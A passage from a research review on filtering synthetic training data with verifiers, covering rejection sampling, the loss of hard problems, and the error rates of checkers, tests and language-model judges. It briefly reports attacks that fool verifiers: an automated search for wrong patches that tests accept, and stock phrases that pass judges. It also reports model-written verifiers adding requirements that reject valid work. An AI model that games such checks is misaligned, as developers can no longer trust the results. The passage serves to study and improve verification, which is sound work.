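Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 50% and half have 5%, and developers keep one accepted output per problem. With two attempts per problem, 76% of the easier problems but only 13% of the harder ones enter the dataset, and about 6% of the dataset is wrong. With sixteen attempts, almost all the easier problems and 68% of the harder ones enter, and the wrong share doubles to about 12%. This increase depends on keeping only one output per problem. If developers keep every accepted output, the expected wrong share is 5% however many attempts they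 make, although the number of wrong examples grows.

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction with human graders. An open model, Qwen3-8B, answered each problem up to eight times, and a verifier compared its final answers with the key. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted answers from each of three groups. They found 28% of the accepted answers faulty when the first two attempts included one accepted and one rejected answer, 35% when the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

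The trend fits the formula, but the faulty share is far higher than a 2% error rate would give. If about half the attempts in the easiest group pass, a faulty share of 28% implies that $e$ is around 22%. This is probably because the grading counted unsound reasoning as a fault even when the final answer was right. Many of these cases are therefore faults of the specification, not the verifier. When two language models graded larger samples, the faulty share showed the same upward trend but was much lower, at most 24% in the hardest group.

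A second experiment shows the effect of repeated attempts more clearly. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answer keys with "0", so that only a wrong output could match those keys. With two attempts per problem, the model matched a false key 4.3% of the time, or about 2.2% per attempt. At that rate, the formula above predicts 30% for sixteen attempts, and the measured figure was 28.1%.

Data with more errors didn't always produce a worse model, and extra hard problems can make up for some extra errors. With the original answer keys, a Llama model scored slightly lower when trained on the results of sixteen attempts than on the results of two (20.7% against 21.7%, averaged over five mathematics tests), while Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher (57.8% against 56.7%).

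### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

The conditioning formula applies to problems as well as outputs. If developers draw the same number of samples for every problem and keep everything that passes, each problem's share of the dataset is proportional to its pass rate. With 20 samples per problem, a problem with a 90% pass rate contributes about 18 examples, while one with a 5% pass rate contributes about one and has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of contributing none.

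In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, then one of the best-regarded synthetic datasets for mathematics. Its builders had sampled solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people had sorted into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level was the largest in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems had no accepted new solution, and it supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

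They addressed this by making more attempts at harder problems, in two ways. "Uniform" keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct solutions, which takes about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 90% and about 800 at 5%. "Prop2Diff" makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. Each version produced a dataset of about 590,000 examples. The sampling took roughly 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, though other developers can reuse the data.

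Llama3-8B scored 4.5 points higher on average across six mathematics benchmarks when trained on Prop2Diff than when trained on an equally large dataset built by ordinary rejection sampling. The gain was only about one point for two models that were already stronger at mathematics. Scores on GSM8K, a set of easy arithmetic problems, fell slightly for all four models tested. Tong and colleagues also tried guaranteeing each hard problem just one solution, but this did little for the score on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples each.

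It follows from the purity formula that balancing the dataset raises the share of wrong examples. In the earlier example, with success rates of 50% and 5% and a 2% false-acceptance rate, keeping every accepted output gave a dataset that was 5% wrong. Taking equal numbers from both kinds of problem makes it 15% wrong. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, not the soundness of the reasoning, so their gains show that balancing was worthwhile despite the added errors, at least for the weaker models.

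Li and colleagues stress that a problem's difficulty also depends on the model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings, so the same one can be hopeless for one model and trivial for another. Tong and colleagues measured failure rates with the model that wrote the solutions, not the models they later trained. They suggest that matching the two might help.

Rao and colleagues propose a newer correction, called PACE, which repairs failures instead of waiting for a rare success. The model makes two attempts at each problem. If one passes and the other fails, they become a preference pair of the kind used for the driving rules. If both fail, the pipeline gives the model one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and the model writes a new solution. The pipeline then removes the final answer from this solution and checks whether the model reaches the same answer from the remaining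 reasoning. If it does, the repaired solution and a failed attempt become a preference pair, with the repaired solution preferred.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail it twice in a row about 90% of the time, so under this method the problem will usually enter the dataset through repair or not at all. PACE took between a fifth and a quarter of the processing time of sixteen-attempt sampling. It scored higher on two of the three main models and 0.3 points lower on the third, though most of these differences are small. A model that knows the answer can write reasoning to fit it. Removing the check on the reasoning lowered the score on Llama by 1.2 points, so the check probably catches some of these cases, but at least one repaired solution that Rao and colleagues print still contains slips.

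### Filtering again and again

In expert iteration, a small bias in the verifier can compound from one round to the next. Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of outputs in style A but only 60% in style B, perhaps because its parser can't read some of B's notation. After one round of filtering, A's share is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 86\%.$$

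If the model learns these proportions exactly, A's share is 90% after the second round and 93% after the third. The pattern is easier to see in the odds, which start at 4 to 1 in favour of A. Each round multiplies them by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, so they are 6, 9 and 13.5 to 1 after the first three rounds. After ten rounds they would be about 231 to 1, and B would have almost disappeared even though it was never worse than A.

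The calculation assumes that each round's data comes only from the latest model, with no original examples mixed in, that developers keep everything that passes, and that retraining reproduces the proportions in the data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes that fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence between the target distribution and the model, so it aims to reproduce those proportions, but no real training run does so perfectly.

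The strongest assumption is that the acceptance rates stay at 90% and 60%. If every round used the same problems and a deterministic verifier, a perfectly retrained model would produce only outputs that had already passed, so the second round would reject nothing and A's share would stay at 86%. The figures of 90% and 93% apply if each round uses new problems and the model has learned how often to use each style but not how to avoid rejection within it. Actual training probably falls between these two cases.

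If the verifier accepted both styles equally often, filtering would leave them at 80% and 20% on average. But if those proportions shifted, nothing would restore them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training signal depends on whether an output is correct, not on how the model divides its probability among correct outputs. A style that drops out of a small dataset by chance may therefore never return.

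The training method can also make a model's solutions less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered distribution is a good target because it keeps every correct solution in its original proportion. The problem, they argue, is that reinforcement learning approaches this target by favouring a few likely solutions and neglecting the others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on Lean problems with GRPO. Many problems became easy for it, but it could no longer solve some that the original model sometimes solved with the same number of attempts. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof sixteen times. A training objective that penalises missing solutions more heavily made fewer problems easy, but only three became unsolvable. This is good evidence for their explanation, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

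### What the rejected attempts contained

Ordinary rejection sampling discards failed attempts, which can show what a model gets wrong. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, did on problems from the DeepMath dataset. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Its wrong answers tended to be more varied on harder problems (correlation 0.55), but on some problems it failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which looks like a consistent misunderstanding.

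Deng and colleagues put some of these failures back into the training data. Each example in their method, TrajFusion, ends with a correct solution. Failed attempts may come before it, each followed by a fixed sentence that prompts the model to reconsider. The number of failed attempts included depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of different wrong answers, up to a maximum, and can be zero. If 12 of 16 attempts fail with four different answers, the product is 3. If all 12 give the same answer, it is only 0.75. The rule therefore includes few failed attempts when the model consistently makes the same mistake, although these seem to be the errors it most needs to unlearn.

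LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0% on six benchmarks when trained on 15,000 TrajFusion examples, compared with 27.9% when trained on the same correct solutions alone. With 100,000 examples, the gain was about three points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra text, since TrajFusion examples are longer. But in a test that changed only the variety of the failed attempts and not their number, varied failures gave a higher score on MATH than repeated ones (43.2% against 40.7%), so the content of the errors seems to matter.

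ATLAS puts failed programs in the question and trains the model to produce the correction. TrajFusion puts failed attempts in the text the model learns to write, so the model may learn to make mistakes and then correct them. TrajFusion also leaves out every problem without a correct solution, so it does nothing for the problems that the filter removes entirely.

Li and colleagues warn that cleaned-up records of successful agent runs often omit failed actions, retries and recoveries. A model trained on such records gets few examples of how to respond when a command fails.

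Some rejected attempts weren't failures at all. If a verifier wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct outputs, then the correct share of the rejected pile is

$$\frac{a f}{a f + (1-a)(1-e)}.$$

For a problem with a 90% success rate, with $f = 5\%$ and $e = 2\%$, 31% of the rejected outputs would be correct. Easy problems give the cleanest accepted data, but a method that presents their rejected attempts as mistakes would train the model to treat some correct work as wrong. TrajFusion's rule reduces this risk somewhat, because it takes few rejected attempts from problems with low error rates.

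## Do models trained on verified examples become better?

When two datasets cover the same problems, models usually learn more from solutions that pass a verifier than from solutions that fail. But filtering also removes hard problems and shrinks the dataset, and several teams have found that models do at least as well when trained on the unfiltered data. Whether researchers kept the problems the same explains much of the disagreement between experiments.

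The best evidence comes from programming, where a language model often writes the tests as well as the solutions. Researchers usually report *pass@1*, the share of benchmark problems a model solves on its first attempt. Some also report *pass@10*, the share it solves at least once in ten attempts.

### Passing and failing solutions to the same problems

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Command 7B, a Cohere model that had only had general training. Most runs used 70,000 synthetic examples. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the problems, solutions and tests for these. They added the same number of public competition examples to every run, plus a few examples unrelated to programming. They trained each version three times and averaged the scores over six benchmarks in four programming languages.

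In one experiment with about 41,000 examples, a model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher than one trained on failing solutions to the same problems.

The labels in this experiment are less strict than their names suggest. The "formally correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the "formally incorrect" ones passed 5%. The experiment therefore compares code that mostly works with code that barely works, and gives little guidance about a solution that fails one test in ten. DeepSeek-V3 also had to produce both a passing and a failing solution for each problem, which is difficult for the hardest problems.

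He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HardTestGen*, made a similar comparison with a model's own solutions. They sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept 4,989 problems with at least one pass and one failure. They then trained the model on one solution per problem. Its pass@1 score fell from 38.5% to 36.0% after training on passing solutions, and to 34.0% after training on failing ones.

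This result is in the same direction as the 3-point result, but it is weak evidence because the benchmark had only 105 problems, so two points is about two problems. A third version, trained on randomly chosen solutions, scored 32.8%, lower than the version trained only on failures. There is no obvious reason why adding some correct solutions would lower the score, so the difference is probably noise.

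### Better tests and more tests

Gureja and colleagues also compared three ways of having a model write tests. For "Minimal" tests, they gave the model only the problem. For "Structured" tests, they added a candidate solution and the Minimal tests, and told the model to cover neglected cases. For "Contrastive" tests, they gave it several candidate solutions and told it to write tests that at least one of them would fail.

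Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. A Minimal test might use the list 1, 5, 3, and a Structured one might add a list with a single element. If one candidate program starts its running maximum at zero, a Contrastive test might use the list −3, −1, because that program would wrongly return 0.

Each version of the dataset contained only solutions that passed all their tests. Replacing Minimal tests with Structured ones raised the average score by 3 points, and Contrastive tests added 1 more. The model trained on the best version scored 7 points above the original Command model, so more than half of that gain came from better tests.

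Increasing the number of tests worked less well. When Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass two tests instead of one, the score rose by 3 points, but it fell when they required three or four. Each extra test disproportionately removed hard problems, according to another model's difficulty ratings of the problems that survived.

Some of those solutions were wrong, but faulty tests add to the loss by rejecting correct ones. If each test independently rejects 5% of correct solutions to easy problems and 20% of correct solutions to hard ones, 81% of the correct solutions to easy problems will pass four tests, but only 41% of those to hard problems will.

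Gureja and colleagues then varied the difficulty directly by comparing two versions of the dataset, both with 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard and 40% easy. The model trained on the version with more hard problems scored 6 points higher, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests to be included. This is twice the gain from replacing Minimal tests with Structured ones.

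They also tried lowering the pass mark while keeping the amount of data fixed. In most languages, the best results came from accepting solutions that passed between 60% and 80% of their tests, but the benefit depends on the tests. On LBPP, a relatively difficult benchmark, reducing the pass mark from 100% to 70% lowered the score by half a point with Minimal tests but raised it by a point with Structured ones. This makes sense because a program that fails three out of ten tests is probably nearly right if the tests are demanding, but may have something basic wrong with it if they are simple.

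The paper's abstract claims a gain of 2 to 4 points from lower pass marks or language-model judges. The paper's discussion of lower pass marks gives no figure above 1 point, so the claim looks overstated for lower pass marks.

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did surprisingly well as judges. Each picked a solution it judged correct from several attempts, without running any code, and the resulting models scored about as well as those trained with Structured tests. Each judge's selection overlapped with the Structured selection by only about 33%, and the two judges' selections overlapped by 49%, so quite different sets of solutions can apparently train about equally good models.

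### When unfiltered data win

Other teams have found that filtering has no effect or makes the model worse. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) took 445,618 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for competition problems with existing tests. Only 151,251 passed the tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the full set, on the passing solutions, and on an equal number of solutions that failed every test.

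| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

A model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained on passing solutions, although the two were nearly level on CodeContests. The experiment shows that a model can learn a lot from solutions that fail, but not that errors are good for it, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems. The examples include R1's reasoning, some of which may be sound even when the final program isn't. For instance, a program that prints its answer in the wrong format can fail every test despite using the right algorithm.

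Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning datasets for *OpenThoughts* and found no answer filter that clearly helped. One experiment started with 45,000 questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each answer that contained Python code, and the researchers used these tests to filter the pool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench after training on 16,000 filtered examples and 38.5% after training on 16,000 random ones. Its scores on two other programming benchmarks were also slightly lower with the filtered data.

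"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" found no clear benefit from filtering answers. For mathematics, R1 wrote 63,200 answers. A model trained on a random half of them averaged 41.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for a model trained on a half selected by having a GPT model check the answers. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%. Results were similar for programming and science, so the final dataset of 1.2 million examples was built without answer filtering.

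The effect may depend on model size. Guha and colleagues trained models on verified and unverified versions of an earlier dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% with verified data and 45.0% with unverified data, while a 32-billion-parameter model did better with verified data, averaging 64.5% compared with 62.1%. Perhaps the larger model gained less from extra examples and lost more from errors, but this is only a guess.

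The way researchers score a model can also exaggerate the effect of a filter, because benchmark answers also have to be checked by a verifier. Guha and colleagues filtered the same mathematics dataset once with a language-model judge and once with Math-Verify, a program that compares answers using fixed rules. When a standard scoring program extracted the answers on the MATH500 benchmark, the model trained on judge-filtered data scored 84.4% and the model trained on Math-Verify-filtered data scored 55.0%. When Math-Verify did the scoring, the gap shrank to 89.0% against 82.2%. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from how the models wrote their answers, not whether the answers were right.

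### Why the results conflict

The results of the programming experiments look more consistent when sorted by what the researchers held fixed. The last column shows how much higher or lower a model scored at pass@1 when trained on passing solutions. The first row averages six benchmarks, and the others use all or part of LiveCodeBench.

| Comparison | Same problems? | Same number of examples? | Effect in points |
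|---|---|---|---:|
| Gureja and colleagues: passing or failing solutions | Yes | Yes | +3 |
| He and colleagues: passing or failing solutions by the same model | Yes | Yes | +2.0 |
| Ahmad and colleagues: passing or failing solutions | No | Yes | −5.3 |
| Guha and colleagues: filtered or random examples | No | Yes | −2.5 |
| He and colleagues: passing or all solutions by R1 | No | No | −7.6 |

In the last comparison, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either all 46,600 of R1's solutions or only the 13,000 that passed. The full set produced the better model, but it was more than three times as large and covered many more problems, so the result shows only that the extra examples helped more than the extra errors hurt.

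The loss of harder problems best explains these results. In Gureja and colleagues' experiments, correct solutions added 3 points and a harder mix of problems added 6, so a filter that improves correctness but removes hard problems can easily do harm overall. Guha and colleagues found that choosing the programming questions a language model rated hardest improved results by 6% over choosing questions at random. The DART-Math results also fit this explanation, since extra solutions to hard problems raised scores.

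Test quality matters because a poor test barely separates good solutions from bad ones. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write only one test per program, and Gureja and colleagues found that one test was too few. Tests can also be too strict. When people wrote new tests for a sample of solutions that synthetic tests had rejected, about half passed. "Failing" data may therefore contain many correct solutions, which would reduce any advantage of the passing data.

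Filtering may also remove long reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, Guha and colleagues found that one reasoning model's wrong answers averaged about 18,200 tokens and its correct ones about 7,800. In a separate experiment with 12,000 examples, removing those with more than 8,192 tokens of reasoning lowered the average score from 51.4% to 42.3%. Some of that drop must come from having fewer examples. Hard problems also need longer reasoning, so length may be another sign of difficulty and not a separate cause.

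The case that losing variety hurts models is weaker. Gureja and colleagues argue that strict tests remove unusual solutions, and that lowering the pass mark helps by keeping them. But a lower pass mark also lets in harder problems and more errors, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety. More variety isn't always better, either. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, training on programming questions from the two best sources gave scores about 5 points higher than training on questions from sixteen.

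If difficulty is the main concern, developers should use a verifier to choose between solutions to the same problem but be much more careful about using it to choose the problems. Evidence from strong models such as R1 suggests that when no solution passes, keeping a failed one may be better than dropping the problem. There is less reason to keep a weaker model's failures, especially if they all contain the same mistake.

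### How accurate does the verifier need to be?

In the experiments with R1, a stronger model supplied the solutions. A model that trains on its own outputs or on those of a similar model risks *model collapse*, a decline in quality caused by training on generated data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) studied how accurate a verifier must be to prevent it.

They began with a simple classifier that must put examples into one of two classes. Another model supplies the training labels, and a share $p$ of these are wrong. The verifier keeps each correct label with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

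$$p^\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and perfectly inaccurate if $p$ is above it.

The accepted data contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio $(1-p)\phi$ to $p\psi$, and the two are equal when $p = p^\star$. The classifier learns the right rule when $p < p^\star$, because most accepted labels are then correct, and the opposite rule when $p > p^\star$, because most are wrong.

Without a verifier, $\phi$ and $\psi$ both equal 1, so the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that keeps every correct label and 2% of the wrong ones raises it to about 98%. If the verifier rejected half of the correct labels, the breakdown point would still be about 96%. False rejections have little effect here because the supply of data is unlimited. In real datasets, they can remove the few correct solutions to a hard problem, which the formula doesn't account for.

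The jump from perfect to useless also depends on unlimited data and only two classes. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found gradual changes instead. With one weak verifier, a classifier trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more, so collecting more data doesn't always make up for a poor verifier.

They then tried a harder task, predicting the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 correct examples. It predicted the eigenvalues to within 1% for about 20% of new matrices. They used it to generate up to 10 million more examples and trained new transformers on those.

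The new models were worse than the original without verification, even with 10 million examples, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect verifier. Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the original at $p^\star \approx 0.65$, which corresponds to keeping about 54% of the wrong answers. Roughly two-thirds of the accepted answers would then still have been wrong.

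Feng and colleagues say that 0.65 is close to the original model's error rate, as the theory predicts. But they had earlier measured that error rate at about 80%, so the match isn't very good. One likely reason is that more than half of the answers outside the 1% tolerance were within 2% of the truth, so a model could still learn something useful from them. The formula is more convincing as a way to rank verifiers, since a higher $p^\star$ generally went with a better model.

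A rough verifier can also be good enough for language tasks. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify the political direction of US Supreme Court opinions, using reasoning written by R1. In one version, they kept only reasoning whose answer matched the majority of R1's five attempts at the question. The resulting model scored 81.9%, close to the 82.8% it scored when they filtered with expert labels, and well above R1's own 73.9%. Guha and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on unfiltered reasoning, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from filtering.

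A better model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues used Llama-2 to write news summaries and tried three ways of selecting the best ones for training. Keeping the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones worked best. A model trained on only 12.5% of the generated summaries, selected this way, beat one trained on the full set of human summaries. The other two methods kept the summaries that were most predictable to either Llama-2 or Llama-3. Selecting with Llama-2 produced a model better than the original, while selecting with Llama-3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random.

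Llama-2 succeeded at selecting its own training data, but the process also introduced new information. The model had been trained on only an eighth of the human-written summaries, and it then generated summaries for the whole collection of articles. Selection could therefore change which articles the next model was trained on, as well as the quality of the summaries.

### One attempt or ten

Better tests seem to matter more in reinforcement learning, where every update depends on the verifier. He et al. built a set of tests called HardTests by having a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to break or slow down flawed solutions. They took the expected outputs from human-written solutions. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, using either HardTests or the weaker tests from an existing dataset called TACO.

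| Version of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before further training | 38.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned on failing solutions | 34.0% | 48.4% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned on random solutions | 32.8% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on passing solutions | 36.0% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO | 37.0% | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 57.9% | 64.8% |

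After training with HardTests, the model solved nine more of the 105 problems within ten attempts than before, but its first-attempt score rose by only about one point. After training with the TACO tests, its first-attempt score fell slightly.

Fine-tuning on passing solutions made the model less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt (pass@1) but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). This can happen when a model becomes less reliable on some problems but starts to solve others occasionally. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, so it scores 50% on both measures. If training gives it a 40% chance of solving each problem per attempt, pass@1 falls to 40%, but pass@10 rises to about 99%. The trained model is then better for someone who can test ten programs and keep one that works, but worse for someone who generates only one.

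A higher pass@10 doesn't prove that the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because it might already have solved them once in a hundred attempts. Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue model, for example, listed its 50 most likely answers for each matrix. At least one was right to within 1% for 60% of matrices, but the top-ranked answer was right for only 19%. A verifier could therefore find many correct answers that the model already produced but didn't rank first.

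An overall score can also hide losses like those of Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean prover. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the trained model solved a net nine more problems, so it may have gained more than nine and lost a few it could solve before.

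## How often do verifiers give the wrong verdict?

A verifier that accepts only 2% of wrong outputs can still produce a dataset that is mostly errors if the problems are hard enough, and many real verifiers accept a larger share. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who wrote it. Programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while the unit tests in standard benchmarks err mostly by accepting faulty programs. Language-model judges usually accept too much, but tests written by language models tend to reject too much.

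Researchers don't always publish a verifier's false-acceptance or false-rejection rate. Some report the share of rejected outputs that were correct, which also depends on how often the model's outputs are correct.

### Answer checkers

A checker that compares characters treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, even after it strips out spaces. Converting both answers to numbers shows that they are equal, and so does using algebra to subtract one from the other. But these methods work only if the software can read the answer, and a stray full stop at the end sometimes prevents that.

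In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers on 4,990 reference answers. Xin rewrote the answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a space, and had each checker compare the rewrites with the originals. Any rejection was a mistake, so the audit needed no human graders.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
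| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Exact match, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same program under two settings, one that looks for the answer in LaTeX and one that looks for it in plain text. Their results differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The string comparison did best overall but rejected about a quarter of the rewrites that converted between fractions and decimals. The checker in the second row rejected none of the rewrites it could parse, but it gave no verdict on the other 12.7%, and a training pipeline that treats a missing verdict as a failure would lose those.

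These percentages don't show how often the checkers fail on real outputs because, as Xin notes, models produce some kinds of variation more often than others. About half of the rewrites used to test Math-Verify's default version changed only spacing or punctuation. That version rejected 37% of those, and these rejections made up 93% of its errors. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different sets of rewrites.

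For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read a random 200 of the 87,000 and found only one wrong answer.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, and the checker rejected a smaller share of all correct answers. The model made four attempts at each of 250,000 problems, or about a million answers. If nearly all were in the required format, roughly 774,000 passed. If almost all of those were right, the model gave about 861,000 correct answers in total, and the checker rejected about 10% of them.

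Other measurements are close to this estimate. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Huang and colleagues in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, while at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general science questions, the checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers, probably because science answers contain more words.

Wording was also the most common cause of error in Xu and colleagues' data. For example, the key might be "any odd number of participants" and the model's answer "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third. Notation differs when, for example, the key is $(-\infty, -5)$ and the model's answer is $k < -5$.

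Some of the cases are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 85.71 as correct when the reference answer is 600/7, and 1.3% when it is 1.27%. If a problem asked for an exact answer, the checker was right to reject a rounded one.

A checker can allow for rounding by ignoring small differences, but it will then accept some wrong answers. The second checker in Xin's table ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. If the task is to count something and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. Overall, the checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers.

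### Unit tests

Unit tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because they catch a fault only if one of their inputs triggers it. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right result for 2023 and 2024. Only a test with a year such as 1900 would expose the mistake.

Liu and colleagues measured wrong verdicts in 2023 with EvalPlus, an extension of the programming benchmark HumanEval. According to Gupta and Joshi, making the test suites 80 times larger lowered models' scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had. Liu and colleagues also found that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

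Larger test suites also give wrong verdicts. On MBPP, another collection of short programming problems, Zhang found that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. Only about half of the disputed programs were wrong, so the extended suite had also rejected many working programs.

The tests for whole software projects also accept some wrong patches. Rajan (2026) built an automated attacker to search for such patches. Gupta and Joshi report that it found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of repairs to real projects. It also succeeded on at least 25.0% of the repair tasks in R2E-Gym.

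These figures are shares of tasks, not false-acceptance rates. For each of those tasks, a determined search can find at least one wrong patch that the tests accept, but the tests may still reject nearly every wrong patch that comes from ordinary attempts to fix the fault. Some of the accepted wrong patches are easy to find, though, as the attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single attempt per task.

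If a language model writes the missing tests, the verifier may go from accepting wrong patches to rejecting correct ones. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to fill these gaps wrongly rejected the reference patch, a correct repair. Developers can catch this mistake by running each new test on the reference patch before using the test.

### Verifiers that models write

Agents increasingly write the verifiers for their own training data, so it matters whether Rajan's result holds more widely. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks that involved calling software tools, changing the state of a system or repairing code. Each model saw the instructions and the working environment but not the reference solution. Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, a mix of valid solutions, ordinary errors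 and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Across models, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of correct ones. On average, the verifiers accepted 79.2% of correct solutions on tool-call tasks, 40.2% on code repair and 27.7% on tasks where correctness depended on the state of a system.

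In the cases that Yin and colleagues examined, verifiers usually gave the wrong verdict because the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the task. In one banking task, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations, but the list left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. Astra tried to test the verifier, but its trial solution didn't include the query either, and Astra used up its budget for running code before any correct solution had passed.

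Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In records from nine of the models, these verifiers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. Such a verifier gets a perfect score when tested only on wrong solutions, but using it to filter a dataset would remove the task entirely. Testing it on one known correct solution would reveal the fault, though Yin and colleagues recommend testing several different ones, because a verifier can accept the expected solution and reject every alternative.

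When GPT-6 Astra used a higher reasoning setting on tool-call tasks, its verifiers accepted 63 more correct solutions. But they also accepted 128 wrong solutions that they had previously rejected, and corrected only three earlier false acceptances.

The original benchmarks' verifiers also had faults. Yin and colleagues audited them before the experiment and discarded 45 of the 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

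### Language-model judges

Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker and a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

Judges seem to respond partly to how a solution looks. Zhao and colleagues gave them responses that contained no answer, only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These rates probably overstate how often ordinary wrong answers pass, because Zhao and colleagues were looking for responses that fool judges.

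One exception is the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones on a test set with artificially corrupted solutions. Developers therefore need to measure the error rates of the judge they plan to use, preferably on the kind of output they plan to filter.

Developers sometimes let several judges vote, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

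Kohli found that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula, if every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, then $n$ judges are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

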